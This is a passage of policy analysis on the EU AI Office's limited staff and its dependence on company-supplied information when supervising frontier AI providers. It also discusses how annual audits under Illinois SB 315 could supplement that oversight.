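Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that, before the Office's powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If all 40 only supervised the ten or so companies that received the safety requests, each company would get about four people. The European Central Bank used about 100 people to review banks' risk models, which drew on years of loan data. The Office can add outside experts and members of the scientific panel, but it will still have to choose a few estimates to examine closely.

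The AI Office also depends on companies for much of what it knows. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. An incident has a victim who may go public, but nobody outside the company will notice if a success rate in a spreadsheet changes from 10% to 7%.

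Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The Code has no such requirement. An annual audit may come months after a model's release, but the AI Office could still use it to check a provider covered by both SB 315 and the AI Act. If the Office needs the audit reports to assess compliance, it could request them under Article 91 of the AI Act and compare them with what the provider told it.
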